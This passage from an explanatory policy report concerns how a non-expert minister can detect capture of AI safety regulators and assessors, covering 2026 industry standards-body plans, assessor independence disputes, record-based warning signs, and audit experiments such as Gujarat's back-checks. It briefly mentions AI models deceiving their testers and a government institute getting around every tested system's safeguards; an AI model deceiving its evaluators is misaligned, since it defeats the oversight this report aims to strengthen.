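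Competition from an agency that investors pay may have improved the credit ratings issued by S&P, which is paid by the companies it rates. Han Xia found in 2014 that S&P's ratings of a company became more accurate after Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, started rating the company too.

A market of paid assessors can mislead the public even if all of them are honest. If a dangerous AI model has a 30% chance of passing any one assessor's tests, and the assessors' errors are unrelated, a developer that tries three assessors and publishes only the best report has a 66% chance of a pass. Issuers of mortgage securities similarly shopped around for ratings before the financial crisis. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. An overseer can check for shopping around without reading test results,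 by requiring each developer to list every assessor it has approached.

Leniency should damage a rating agency's reputation, and this was more likely to happen in bond markets than it will be in AI, because bond defaults are public and fairly common. But many investors needed high ratings to satisfy rules on what they could hold, so they cared less about accuracy. A law requiring AI developers to buy oversight could create the same demand for certificates. Customers who bear the losses, such as hospitals or insurers, would be more likely to want an accurate assessment.

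### The plans of 2026

Over the summer, the US government and AI developers discussed a single private regulator. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA regulates American brokers, who fund it, and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes the AI version, to which developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later a condition of release in the United States.

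Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for a body under the SEC. The plan would have given the AI industry and Wall Street a larger part in setting safety standards. Developers had a legitimate reason to want a more predictable regulator, since they had complained that June's restrictions on new models were ad hoc.

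OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Within two weeks the plan no longer included a government overseer. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the administration. The three companies now intended to start the body themselves. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors, but nobody had yet explained how it would enforce any of this.

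The companies first asked for a government overseer, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that they wanted a soft regulator. The arrangement is still risky, because three developers would write the standards for their own inspections and control who may carry them out. The power to certify auditors may matter more than the standards, because a strict auditor that lost certification would also lose its clients.

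Smaller companies have the opposite worry, that larger ones will use safety standards to shut them out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but established companies have used private standards to block competitors before. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wiring, faced a proposal to allow plastic conduit in the National Electrical Code. A private association writes the code, and many states adopt it as law. The steel companies and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to such tactics. Someone who knew nothing about conduit could have detected the scheme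 by asking who had paid the new members' fees.

On 29 September the White House settled for a looser arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation. The companies promised four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The accord leaves room for a stricter regime by mentioning possible future laws. Trump also plans to create a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

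| Plan | Who would set the standards | Government's role | Last reported state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | A board of independent technical experts, with mostly industry money | Federal oversight | A proposal from July, which the companies then took up themselves |
| The administration's FINRA-like body | The AI industry and Wall Street, jointly | Supervision by the SEC | Under White House review in July; by September, a draft order for federal oversight had stalled |
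| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | A body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would found | None | Launch planned for the end of 2026 or early 2027 |
| White House accord | Each signatory, with its own auditors | A voluntary agreement, plus a planned ten-person board to oversee AI safety | Signed on 29 September; Anthropic and OpenAI have since named outside assessors |

### FINRA's board

The securities industry influenced FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which owned and policed the Nasdaq stock market. Nasdaq dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), two academics, William Christie and Paul Schultz, examined quotes for 100 heavily traded shares, largely by counting fractions. They found that dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8, for 70 of the shares.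 This kept the gap between the buying and selling price at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents, and investors paid the difference. In 1996 the SEC concluded that dealers had undue influence over the NASD and that it had failed to police them properly.

The NASD then agreed to give at least half the seats on its board to people outside the industry. FINRA's rules go further and require public governors to outnumber industry governors. Brokerage firms elect some of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium and large firms, so the largest firms can't take every industry seat.

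The Council on Foreign Relations' article describes a remaining worry, "composition drift". Public governors can acquire conflicts of interest over time, and the board's priorities can shift even though the official count of public and industry seats stays the same. Suppose a board has 11 public governors, 10 from the industry and a chief executive. If two public governors start to vote with the industry, perhaps because they have joined the boards of financial companies, the industry has a majority of 12 votes out of 22. An overseer should therefore check the governors' other jobs every year, not only when they join.

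Industry influence would be harder to balance in an AI regulator than in FINRA, which oversees more than 3,000 firms, many of them small and with different interests. No single firm can threaten FINRA's budget by leaving. If three developers supplied most of an AI regulator's money, any one of them could threaten its budget that way. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests keeping industry money away from whoever defines "safe" and "tested", and spending it on shared testing equipment instead.

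Gadinis prefers accounting as a model. International accounting standards began in 1973 with a committee that the profession's own bodies ran like a club. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules until the committee changed. In 2001 the members of a new board gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over appointments. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

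This separation protects the people who write the standards, but not the auditors who apply them. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the United States had had an independent accounting standards board for nearly 30 years. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. An AI standards board could be entirely independent and still depend on assessors who want to keep their clients.

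### Assessors that developers choose

The White House accord leaves the choice of assessor to the developers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could therefore keep its promise with a thorough inspection and another with a superficial one. An assessor might also review safety controls it had helped design. Desai's company sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord is one page long and anyone can check the criticism against it.

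Some signatories have written their own definitions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold the company's shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic has given employee-like access to staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and also uses the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025 the two companies announced a business partnership under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would train on Anthropic's models. It is hard to see how Accenture meets Anthropic's test unless its evaluators work quite separately from that business.

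METR is closer to the ideal. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Its recent work on Anthropic shows how much the terms of an agreement can matter even when the developer pays no fee.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers reported that the company removed nothing and that none of their conclusions changed. That is reassuring about this review, but if a company has a veto, the public sees only the reviews it allows.

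Under newer terms, METR could reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the missing parts. It used this right in November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent about 11 weeks with internal data, interviewed employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That could well be true, but the redactions leave a minister with little means of checking METR's conclusion.

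The same day, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An assessor that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left that out. The disagreement was mild, though, and didn't stop a release. The finding on faster progress is harder to interpret because it could alarm regulators but also impress investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

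### The AEF-1 conditions and their critics

Assessors have tried to define independence themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR, has a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for outside assessments. METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), so METR helped write a standard that it now has to meet. In a field this small, it would have been hard to find qualified people with no stake in the standard.

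The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman is the standard's most detailed critic. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traced the links between AI companies, wealthy donors and the Forum's members. People involved in the Forum replied by referring him to AEF-1. He then examined its clauses in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, published on 3 December.

**Recent employment.** AEF-1's checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS asks contributors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI, joined METR and was credited on a METR report that covered OpenAI. The report's checklist didn't mention his earlier job. The omission is a gap in the checklist,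 but it doesn't show whether a former employee would favor the developer or be biased against it. Wired reported that Cunningham had left OpenAI with complaints that its economic research was turning into advocacy. A disclosure rule would let readers weigh both possibilities.

**Job offers.** The same question doesn't cover job offers that an evaluator has not yet accepted. According to Bak-Coleman, one of the evaluators in METR's November assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time, and the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. He cites the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR didn't hide the talks, and nothing suggests that they changed the findings. But disclosure is a weak remedy for such a direct conflict of interest. Under American accountants' professional rules, an auditor who is discussing a job with a client has to leave the audit. METR could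 easily adopt a similar rule if it had other staff who could do the work, and the rule would also protect the evaluator from suspicion.

**Competitors' stakes.** AEF-1 forbids the developer under assessment from controlling the assessor. It requires disclosure of a competitor's shares in the assessor but doesn't forbid a competitor from controlling it. OpenAI named the research company Goodfire as one of its assessors in November, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A competitor's stake could make an assessor too harsh, or too lenient if both developers benefit from low standards. American heart specialists' rules for writing medical guidelines offer a middle course by letting experts with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on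 the affected recommendations.

An evaluator's family and friends can create conflicts of interest. In Bak-Coleman's invented example, an evaluator gives his shares in a developer to his sister and then assesses the company, and no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist covers this. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts of interest. An honest evaluator would presumably read that as including his sister's shares, but a dishonest one could say that the checklist has no question about them. METR's own policy uses a broader test: whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less.

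**Funders.** Bak-Coleman objects that donors to assessors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He describes billionaires who invest in developers and also fund the charities that support assessors, and asks how people would react if investors in oil companies paid for those companies' assessors. Readers should know about such stakes, but the likely direction of bias is less clear than with oil. Many of these donors give because they fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, and they might prefer alarming findings. A donor who owned a large share of one developer could also want strict findings about the others. To check for bias, an overseer would need to compare an assessor's reports on companies in which its donors had invested with its reports on other companies.

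**Future access.** A developer can decline to invite an assessor back, and Bak-Coleman thinks this is the problem AEF-1 can do least about. METR doesn't depend on fees, but its work depends on access to unreleased models. The British AI Security Institute has the same weakness, although a government has other ways to put pressure on a company.

Before Bak-Coleman's criticism, the AI Evaluator Forum had already asked for more than AEF-1 guarantees in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September and signed by more than 100 people. The signatories want developers to accept assessors that are not owned or governed by the developer, do no other significant business with it, and take no payment that depends on the findings. They also ask for protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues after an unflattering report.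 Developers could remove only a few kinds of sensitive information, within a time limit. These conditions address some of the objections about money and access, but the letter has no rule on former employees or job offers beyond a general duty to disclose and reduce conflicts.

The signatories also want assessors to have the same access as a developer's highly privileged employees. An assessor who works alongside the staff will learn more than one who is only sent results, but may also come to see things as they do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants and limits how many years an inspector can stay at the same plant. AI assessors could also rotate between developers if there were enough of them.

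Several proposals would go further and break the link between the developer and its assessor. One is to choose assessors at random. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests pooling developers' payments in a common fund, and the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes routing money and accreditation through a clearinghouse. Until such a system exists, a minister can at least read the contract between a developer and its assessor and check whether it guarantees the assessor access to the next model, whatever the last report concluded.

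## What a non-expert can learn from the regulator's records

A minister can read the regulator's meeting logs, budget, waivers and draft reports without knowing how a model works, but almost all of these records are ambiguous. For example, a regulator that met one developer 40 times last year may have been taking its advice or interrogating it. To interpret that number, the minister needs to have decided in advance what an honest regulator's records would look like.

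### Writing a baseline before any suspicion

Before the regulator starts work, if possible, the overseer should write down what it must achieve, what it must publish and what result would count as failure. For an invented testing institute, the baseline might be:

- The institute tests every model that the law covers before release, for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and checks that the developer has fixed any serious fault.
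- Within 60 days of each test it publishes a summary, which lists any tests it planned and did not run. Every three months it publishes its meetings with developers and the waivers it has granted.
- It has failed if a developer releases a model with a known serious fault and the institute has given no written reason for allowing it. It has also failed if it drops more than a fifth of its planned tests in a year, or if outsiders find a serious fault that a planned test should have caught.

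Specialists would have to help define a serious fault. Once the definition is on paper, though, a clerk could check most of the list.

Most of the baseline should come from the law, if there is one. If testing is voluntary, the minister can put the baseline in a public letter to the regulator. The baseline has to name the goals, because the specialists whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different ones. Without a list, the regulator's critics and defenders can each judge it by whichever goal best supports their case.

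Choosing the warning signs in advance also protects an honest regulator, because somebody who searches its files long enough will probably find something that looks bad. If an honest regulator has a 5% chance of looking bad on any one sign, and the signs are unrelated, it has a 64% chance of looking bad on at least one of 20.

Developers should be able to comment publicly on the baseline, since they may notice a requirement that nobody could meet. But they shouldn't decide what counts as failure, because then even a captured regulator would pass. The overseer should keep every earlier version, so that anyone can see when a requirement became easier and who asked for the change.

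AI changes quickly, so an honest regulator will sometimes need to depart from the baseline. Bank regulators have a way of handling this. When they decide how much extra capital banks must hold, they look at a measure of whether lending has grown unusually fast relative to the economy. They can depart from what the measure suggests, but they have to address it in public. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes the same arrangement for AI, with a public measure of how fast capabilities are advancing. A minister who can't do the calculation can still check that the regulator has given an explanation, and ask someone independent whether it is a good one.

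A regulator will be tempted to game any number in the baseline. If it has to test each model for 1,000 hours, it could do all of that testing with no more access than an ordinary customer has. Mehta suggests weighting each hour by the tester's access and independence. With weights of 0.2 for a customer's access and 1 for full access, 1,000 hours with a customer's access would count for less than 300 hours with full access (200 against 300), if the testers were equally independent. Those weights are placeholders, but a minister can ask for the hours at each level of access without choosing weights.

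Mehta also adapts a remedy for banks that choose favourable assumptions when they calculate their own risk. A developer would report one figure from its own method and one from a standard method, so that anyone could see the gap between them.

### What each record measures

| Record | What it measures | Innocent cause of a worrying result | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting logs | Who gets officials' time | Developers hold the information that officials need | Talk by phone or at social events; invite critics to one crowded meeting to balance the count |
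| Staff moves | How far officials' careers depend on developers | Few people have the skills | Hire the official through a law firm or consultancy |
| Sources of funds | Who could hurt the regulator by withdrawing money | The legislature wanted to spare taxpayers | Give through a foundation, or give computing time instead of cash |
| Drafts and industry submissions | Whose wording or ideas entered a rule | The company spotted a real mistake | Paraphrase, or submit through a trade association |
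| Waivers | How often the regulator lifts a duty, and for whom | The rule does not fit a new kind of model | Call the waiver "guidance", or quietly decide not to enforce the rule |
| Missed deadlines | Which work the regulator neglects | Too few staff, or a model that arrived late | Publish an almost empty document on time |
| Findings softened between draft and final report | Whether someone weakened the testers' conclusions | New evidence, or an overstated first draft | Agree the wording by phone before anyone writes a draft |
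| Penalties | Whether breaking a rule costs anything | Developers obeyed the rules | Impose many small fines for paperwork and none for dangerous faults |

Wei and colleagues warn that people can allege capture prematurely, while debate about a rule continues. An overseer who finds one of these signs should look for an innocent cause first. The best way is usually to compare one part of the record with another.

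Meeting logs partly reflect who asks for meetings. *Beholden to lobbies?* (Fraczek, 2013) reports that Jan Philipp Albrecht, who steered the EU's data protection law through the European Parliament, received nine times as many invitations from lobbyists as from other interest groups. His diary could have looked lopsided even if he had accepted the same share from each side, and he turned out to be a firm defender of privacy. One specialist told Wei and colleagues that elected officials feel they have to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. A log should therefore include the requests that officials refused. If officials accept 60% of requests from developers and 15% of those from everyone else, they are choosing to favour developers.

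The dates matter most for staff moves. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees recalled that a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer had become a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Microsoft is one of the largest companies in the field, so it might have had two seats anyway. An overseer would want to know who proposed the second seat and whether any other large company asked for two.

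An overseer can sort missed deadlines by who gains from the delay. A regulator that is short of staff should be late with most things. If it meets its deadlines for 19 of 20 licence applications but only two of ten investigations, a staff shortage is a less likely explanation. A shortage could still be the cause, because a company waiting for a licence will press officials harder than the public will press them to finish an investigation.

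To judge whether softening a finding was justified, the overseer needs every dated draft and a record of who asked for each change and why. Suppose the testers wrote that a model gives amateurs "substantial help" with cyberattacks, but the published wording is "some help in certain conditions". The change may be a correction if they ran more tests in between, but the regulator needs to explain it if the only thing that happened in between was a call from the developer. Testers who know that a minister will read their drafts may write less in them. The overseer can reduce this problem by requiring the team to record a pass, a fail or "uncertain" for every planned test on the day the test finishes.

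Penalties are perhaps the hardest record to interpret, because a perfectly effective regulator might never need to impose one. The overseer can compare them with the violations the regulator recorded. If the regulator recorded 30 serious violations and fined nobody, developers' good behaviour can't explain the lack of fines, though officials may have persuaded them to fix the faults. A regulator might also approve nine in ten waiver requests from the largest developers and three in ten from smaller ones. Large companies can afford to prepare better applications, which could explain the gap, so the overseer should read the regulator's reasons for a few similar requests that had different outcomes.

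### LobbyPlag and copied wording

Comparing drafts with industry submissions is the only check on this list that software can largely automate. In early 2013 the privacy campaigner Max Schrems noticed that dozens of proposed amendments to the EU's data protection law matched, word for word, papers from Amazon, eBay, the American Chamber of Commerce and the European Banking Federation. Members of the European Parliament often did not remember their own amendments, according to Privacy International's *Amazon and eBay lobbyists found to be writing EU data protection law*. Journalists and software developers used the evidence to build a website called LobbyPlag, as Open Knowledge Foundation's *Lobbyplag* (2013) recounts. The site later tracked 3,100 amendments, according to Civic Tech Field Guide.

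A simple program for this comparison splits each document into overlapping runs of, say, eight words. An amendment of 50 words contains 43 such runs. If 40 of them also appear in a company's paper, the overlap is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The program must first remove any wording that both documents took from the original bill, or it will report that wording as a match.

Open Rights Group's *LobbyPlag brief* (2020) reports that between 22% and 26% of the amendments proposed by each of three British MEPs contained text from lobbyists. The three MEPs proposed the same passage from the American Chamber of Commerce in three committees, and it would have led to lower fines. Another amendment matched a paper from Amazon and eBay exactly. It removed or weakened a protection in the Commission's draft, which said that a person's consent was not a valid basis for using their data if the company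 had far more power than they did.

Copying shows where an amendment's wording came from, but not whether it did any harm. *What drives the European Parliament?* (Moulonguet, 2016) reports that MEPs eventually tabled 3,998 amendments to the law, and that a parliamentary official estimated 90% came from industry. Yet in March 2014 the Parliament voted by 621 to 10 for a text with stronger privacy protections and larger fines than the Commission had proposed. Moulonguet mainly credits Albrecht and the committee that led the work, in which MEPs had to justify their amendments to colleagues. The industry's amendments could still have succeeded if the law had attracted less attention. Edward Snowden had revealed mass surveillance by the American government in June 2013, and LobbyPlag had embarrassed some of the people who copied.

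Privacy groups also supplied text that MEPs copied. Horten (2013), in *EU privacy lobbying amendments*, found a striking number of such amendments and asked why copying should be bad only when the text comes from companies. She thought an automated list was a useful tip-off, but that someone still had to work out what each change would do and why it was harmful. The MEP Eva Lichtenberger replied to similar criticism in The Independent that the two sides were not balanced, because industry had sent hundreds of submissions and campaigners far fewer. LobbyPlag's makers did not object to legislators relying on experts, but to legislators hiding whom they had listened to or listening to only one side.

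Text comparison also misses deletions, which contain no copied words, and very small edits. Some MEPs proposed deleting the entire requirement for companies to appoint a data protection officer, which went further than the European Banking Federation had asked. Two other MEPs changed "shall" to "should" in the same requirement, which turned a duty into a recommendation. A program that looks for long matching passages would miss that change, but a minister would understand it at once.

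A more recent comparison had to rely on matching ideas rather than matching wording. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of changes to EU data protection and AI rules. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the proposals with industry papers. The trade association DigitalEurope had asked the Commission to clarify that data under a code or pseudonym is not personal data for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify anyone from it. The Commission proposed much the same rule in different words. Matching positions are weaker evidence than matching sentences, because several groups may want the same thing. Even the two campaign groups, harsh critics of the technology companies, concluded that insurers were mainly responsible for one of the changes.

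An AI regulator could publish every submission alongside the final rule and give a reason for each request it accepted. The overseer could then focus on accepted requests that make a goal in the baseline harder to reach.

### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service inspected oil platforms off the American coast, and people still cite it as a textbook case of capture. That reputation comes largely from the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010), an investigation of the agency's office in Lake Charles, Louisiana. Investigators interviewed 15 inspectors and supervisors and read hundreds of emails and financial disclosure forms, but their findings were more limited than many people remember.

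| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors accepted gifts from oil companies | Several admitted to free meals and places at shooting or fishing events; emails and photographs documented a trip to a football game | Confirmed |
| An inspector examined a company's platforms while negotiating a job there | His emails and the inspection records | Confirmed |
| Company staff filled in inspection forms in pencil, and inspectors wrote over them in ink | One confidential source | Not established |
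| Inspectors overlooked violations in return for gifts | Inspectors denied it, but one had written of accepting gifts from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway" | Not established |

The claim about the pencil became famous, and HuffPost's *Interior Department IG Report* quoted a New York Times article that presented it as fact. Investigators had checked 556 files and found a few in which the pencil and ink differed, but they couldn't tell whether any were fraudulent. A lead inspector told them that his colleagues often used pencil and routinely signed each other's names. This poor record-keeping made the allegation almost impossible to prove or disprove.

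The official disclosure forms were nearly useless for detecting gifts. Gifts had been common at the office until early 2007, when the agency dismissed a regional supervisor, Don Howard, for accepting them. Yet only one employee in the whole Gulf of Mexico region reported any gifts on the forms for 2005 to 2009. The emails were far more informative because nobody had written them for an auditor.

Howard's own case shows that a gift may be worth far less than a favour. He accepted trips and other gifts worth about $6,678 from a drilling company. He then improperly issued a letter, apparently at the company's request, that seemed important to its attempt to collect $90 million in insurance. He pleaded guilty to making a false statement about the gifts and received a year's probation.

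Many of the inspectors and oil workers had known each other since childhood. These friendships are not capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, because the companies did not create them, but they made it easier for a gift to seem harmless. The investigators finished their report in March 2010, weeks before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, so it is not evidence about the cause of that disaster. The Interior Department asked the inspector general to find out whether the misconduct had continued under ethics rules introduced in 2009, according to the department's *Salazar* (2010).

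The inspector who was negotiating a job left behind some numbers. He had inspected the company's platforms 47 times between October 2007 and May 2008 and recorded 16 violations. After the job talks began in June, he inspected four more and recorded none. This looks damning, but if each of the 16 violations came from a different inspection, an unbiased inspector would still have four clean inspections in a row about 19% of the time:

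(31/47)^4 ≈ 0.19

If he had found two violations at each of only eight inspections, the figure would be 47%. He broke the ethics rules by inspecting a prospective employer without permission, but four inspections are too few to show that he treated it leniently.

### Fifteen clean reviews

A longer run of clean results would be harder to explain by chance. In an invented example, independent inspectors find a serious problem in 20% of the models they review, and a regulator's last 15 reviews have found none. If the regulator were just as thorough, and the reviews were unrelated, the probability of this would be:

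0.8^15 ≈ 3.5%

This is the probability that a thorough regulator would find nothing in 15 reviews, not the probability that the regulator is honest. An incompetent regulator would also find nothing. But the result would justify a closer look, and a minister could calculate it on a phone.

The answer depends heavily on the 20%, known as the base rate, and on the number of reviews.

| Share of models with a serious problem | 5 clean reviews | 15 clean reviews | 30 clean reviews |
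|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 46% | 21% |
| 10% | 59% | 21% | 4% |
| 20% | 33% | 3.5% | 0.1% |

The left-hand column will often apply to AI regulators, because a testing body may review only a few models a year from each of the half-dozen leading developers. Successive models from one company also tend to share safeguards, so 15 reviews may provide much less evidence than 15 independent ones would. If the 15 reviews covered five versions of each of three models, and all versions of a model shared the same faults, the probability of 15 clean reviews would be 0.8^3, or 51%.

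Overseers may not see the reviews at all. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI, the American testing body, to stop publishing its assessments of leading models. If the report is right, the assessments are missing because of a political order, and overseers could not judge the testers' independence from developers by counting published reports.

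The base rate of serious problems is also uncertain and depends on what counts as serious. The British AI Security Institute got around the safeguards of every system it had tested, so even one report of unbreakable safeguards would need explaining. Nobody has a reliable rate for rarer faults, such as a model deceiving its testers.

The best comparison would be another government's review of the same model, but such reviews are becoming harder to get. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports in September that the British institute would not receive the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The reason may be unrelated to the institute's earlier findings, but an overseer in either country still loses a way to check its own testers.

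Other comparisons are weaker but easier to make. An overseer can compare the regulator's findings on one developer with its findings on the others, although some developers may be safer. It can compare reviews from before and after a new director arrived or a developer began paying for the work, as long as the tests stayed the same. It can also list the serious faults that users and researchers find in the months after release, and count how many the regulator had reported. Millions of users will find some faults that a small team could not, so the count is fairest if it includes only faults that the planned tests were meant to cover.

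### When the records are secret

Some records have to stay secret, but a captured regulator would give the same reasons for secrecy as an honest one. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the US administration declined to release key documents about its confidential testing framework, despite a September agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

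An overseer can learn a good deal without making sensitive material public:

1. Ask for a list of the withheld documents, with the date, author, general subject and reason for secrecy of each. American courts often require such a list when an agency withholds documents in a freedom-of-information case.
2. Publish the counts. The number of tests that a regulator planned, ran and dropped is rarely a secret worth keeping, and neither is the number of findings that it changed after a developer saw the draft.
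3. Have the regulator deposit a dated copy of each draft with the audit office on the day it is written, so that nobody can rewrite the history of a report later.
4. Let a few auditors with security clearance read a random sample of full reports and say whether the public summaries are fair.
5. Set a date on which secrecy ends, such as six months after the developer fixes a fault, unless the regulator gives a new reason.

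Developers will resist some of this, and they reasonably worry about what a government might do with their data. Mehta suggests that the law should limit the use of such reports to safety, penalize any other use, and let developers leave out the model itself and commercially sensitive details. With those protections, developers would have a weaker case for objecting to an auditor counting dropped tests.

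The cleared auditors can also check whether secrecy favours particular companies. A regulator that publishes 18 of its 20 favourable reports but only two of its ten unfavourable ones might be hiding bad news, or it might be withholding reports because details of dangerous flaws are more sensitive. The auditors should look for similar flaws in different developers' models and check whether the regulator kept them all secret. If the regulator won't even list what it is withholding, that doesn't prove capture, but the minister should stop relying on its assurances.

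## How to test inspectors without technical expertise

A regulator's records can show that somebody changed a report, but not whether the original test results were true. An overseer who can't judge a result can still find out whether the inspector reported it honestly, either by getting a second result to compare it with or by knowing the right answer before the inspection starts.

### Back-checks

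A back-check repeats part of an inspection to see whether the first report was true. For an AI regulator, it might work like this:

1. The inspector files every test result, with the exact version of the model and the settings, before anyone decides what to re-check.
2. The overseer picks a fifth of the results by lot.
3. A second team, which does no business with the developer or the inspector, repeats those tests on a stored copy of the same version.
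4. A clerk compares the two sets of numbers.
5. If they differ by more than a margin fixed in advance, the inspector has to explain why, and faces a penalty that the overseer announced at the start.

Two honest teams will get slightly different results because a model's answers vary from run to run. An honest inspector's errors should fall on both sides of the second team's results, whereas an inspector who wants to please the developer will mostly err towards calling the model safe. Officials can notice this pattern just by subtracting one team's results from the other's.

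The overseer needs to re-check only a small share of the results. If an inspector has falsified five results, a random fifth of all the results has about a 67% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.8^5). With ten false results, the chance is 89%.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that back-checks help comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator.

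Since 1996 Gujarat's High Court had required heavily polluting plants to commission an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The system had safeguards on paper: auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors had presumably skipped some of the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and hardly reviewed them. The industry went to court to have the audits abolished on the grounds that the regulator did not follow them up, but it lost.

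The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
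- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particulates (soot and dust) from boiler chimneys, but 59% of the colleges' readings were over it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just under the limit.

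| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings, for all pollutants, that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | about 29% | about 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new system. Under the old one, some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, which suggests that the auditors were making up a safe-looking number instead of measuring. Incompetence can't explain much of the false reporting, because several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one.

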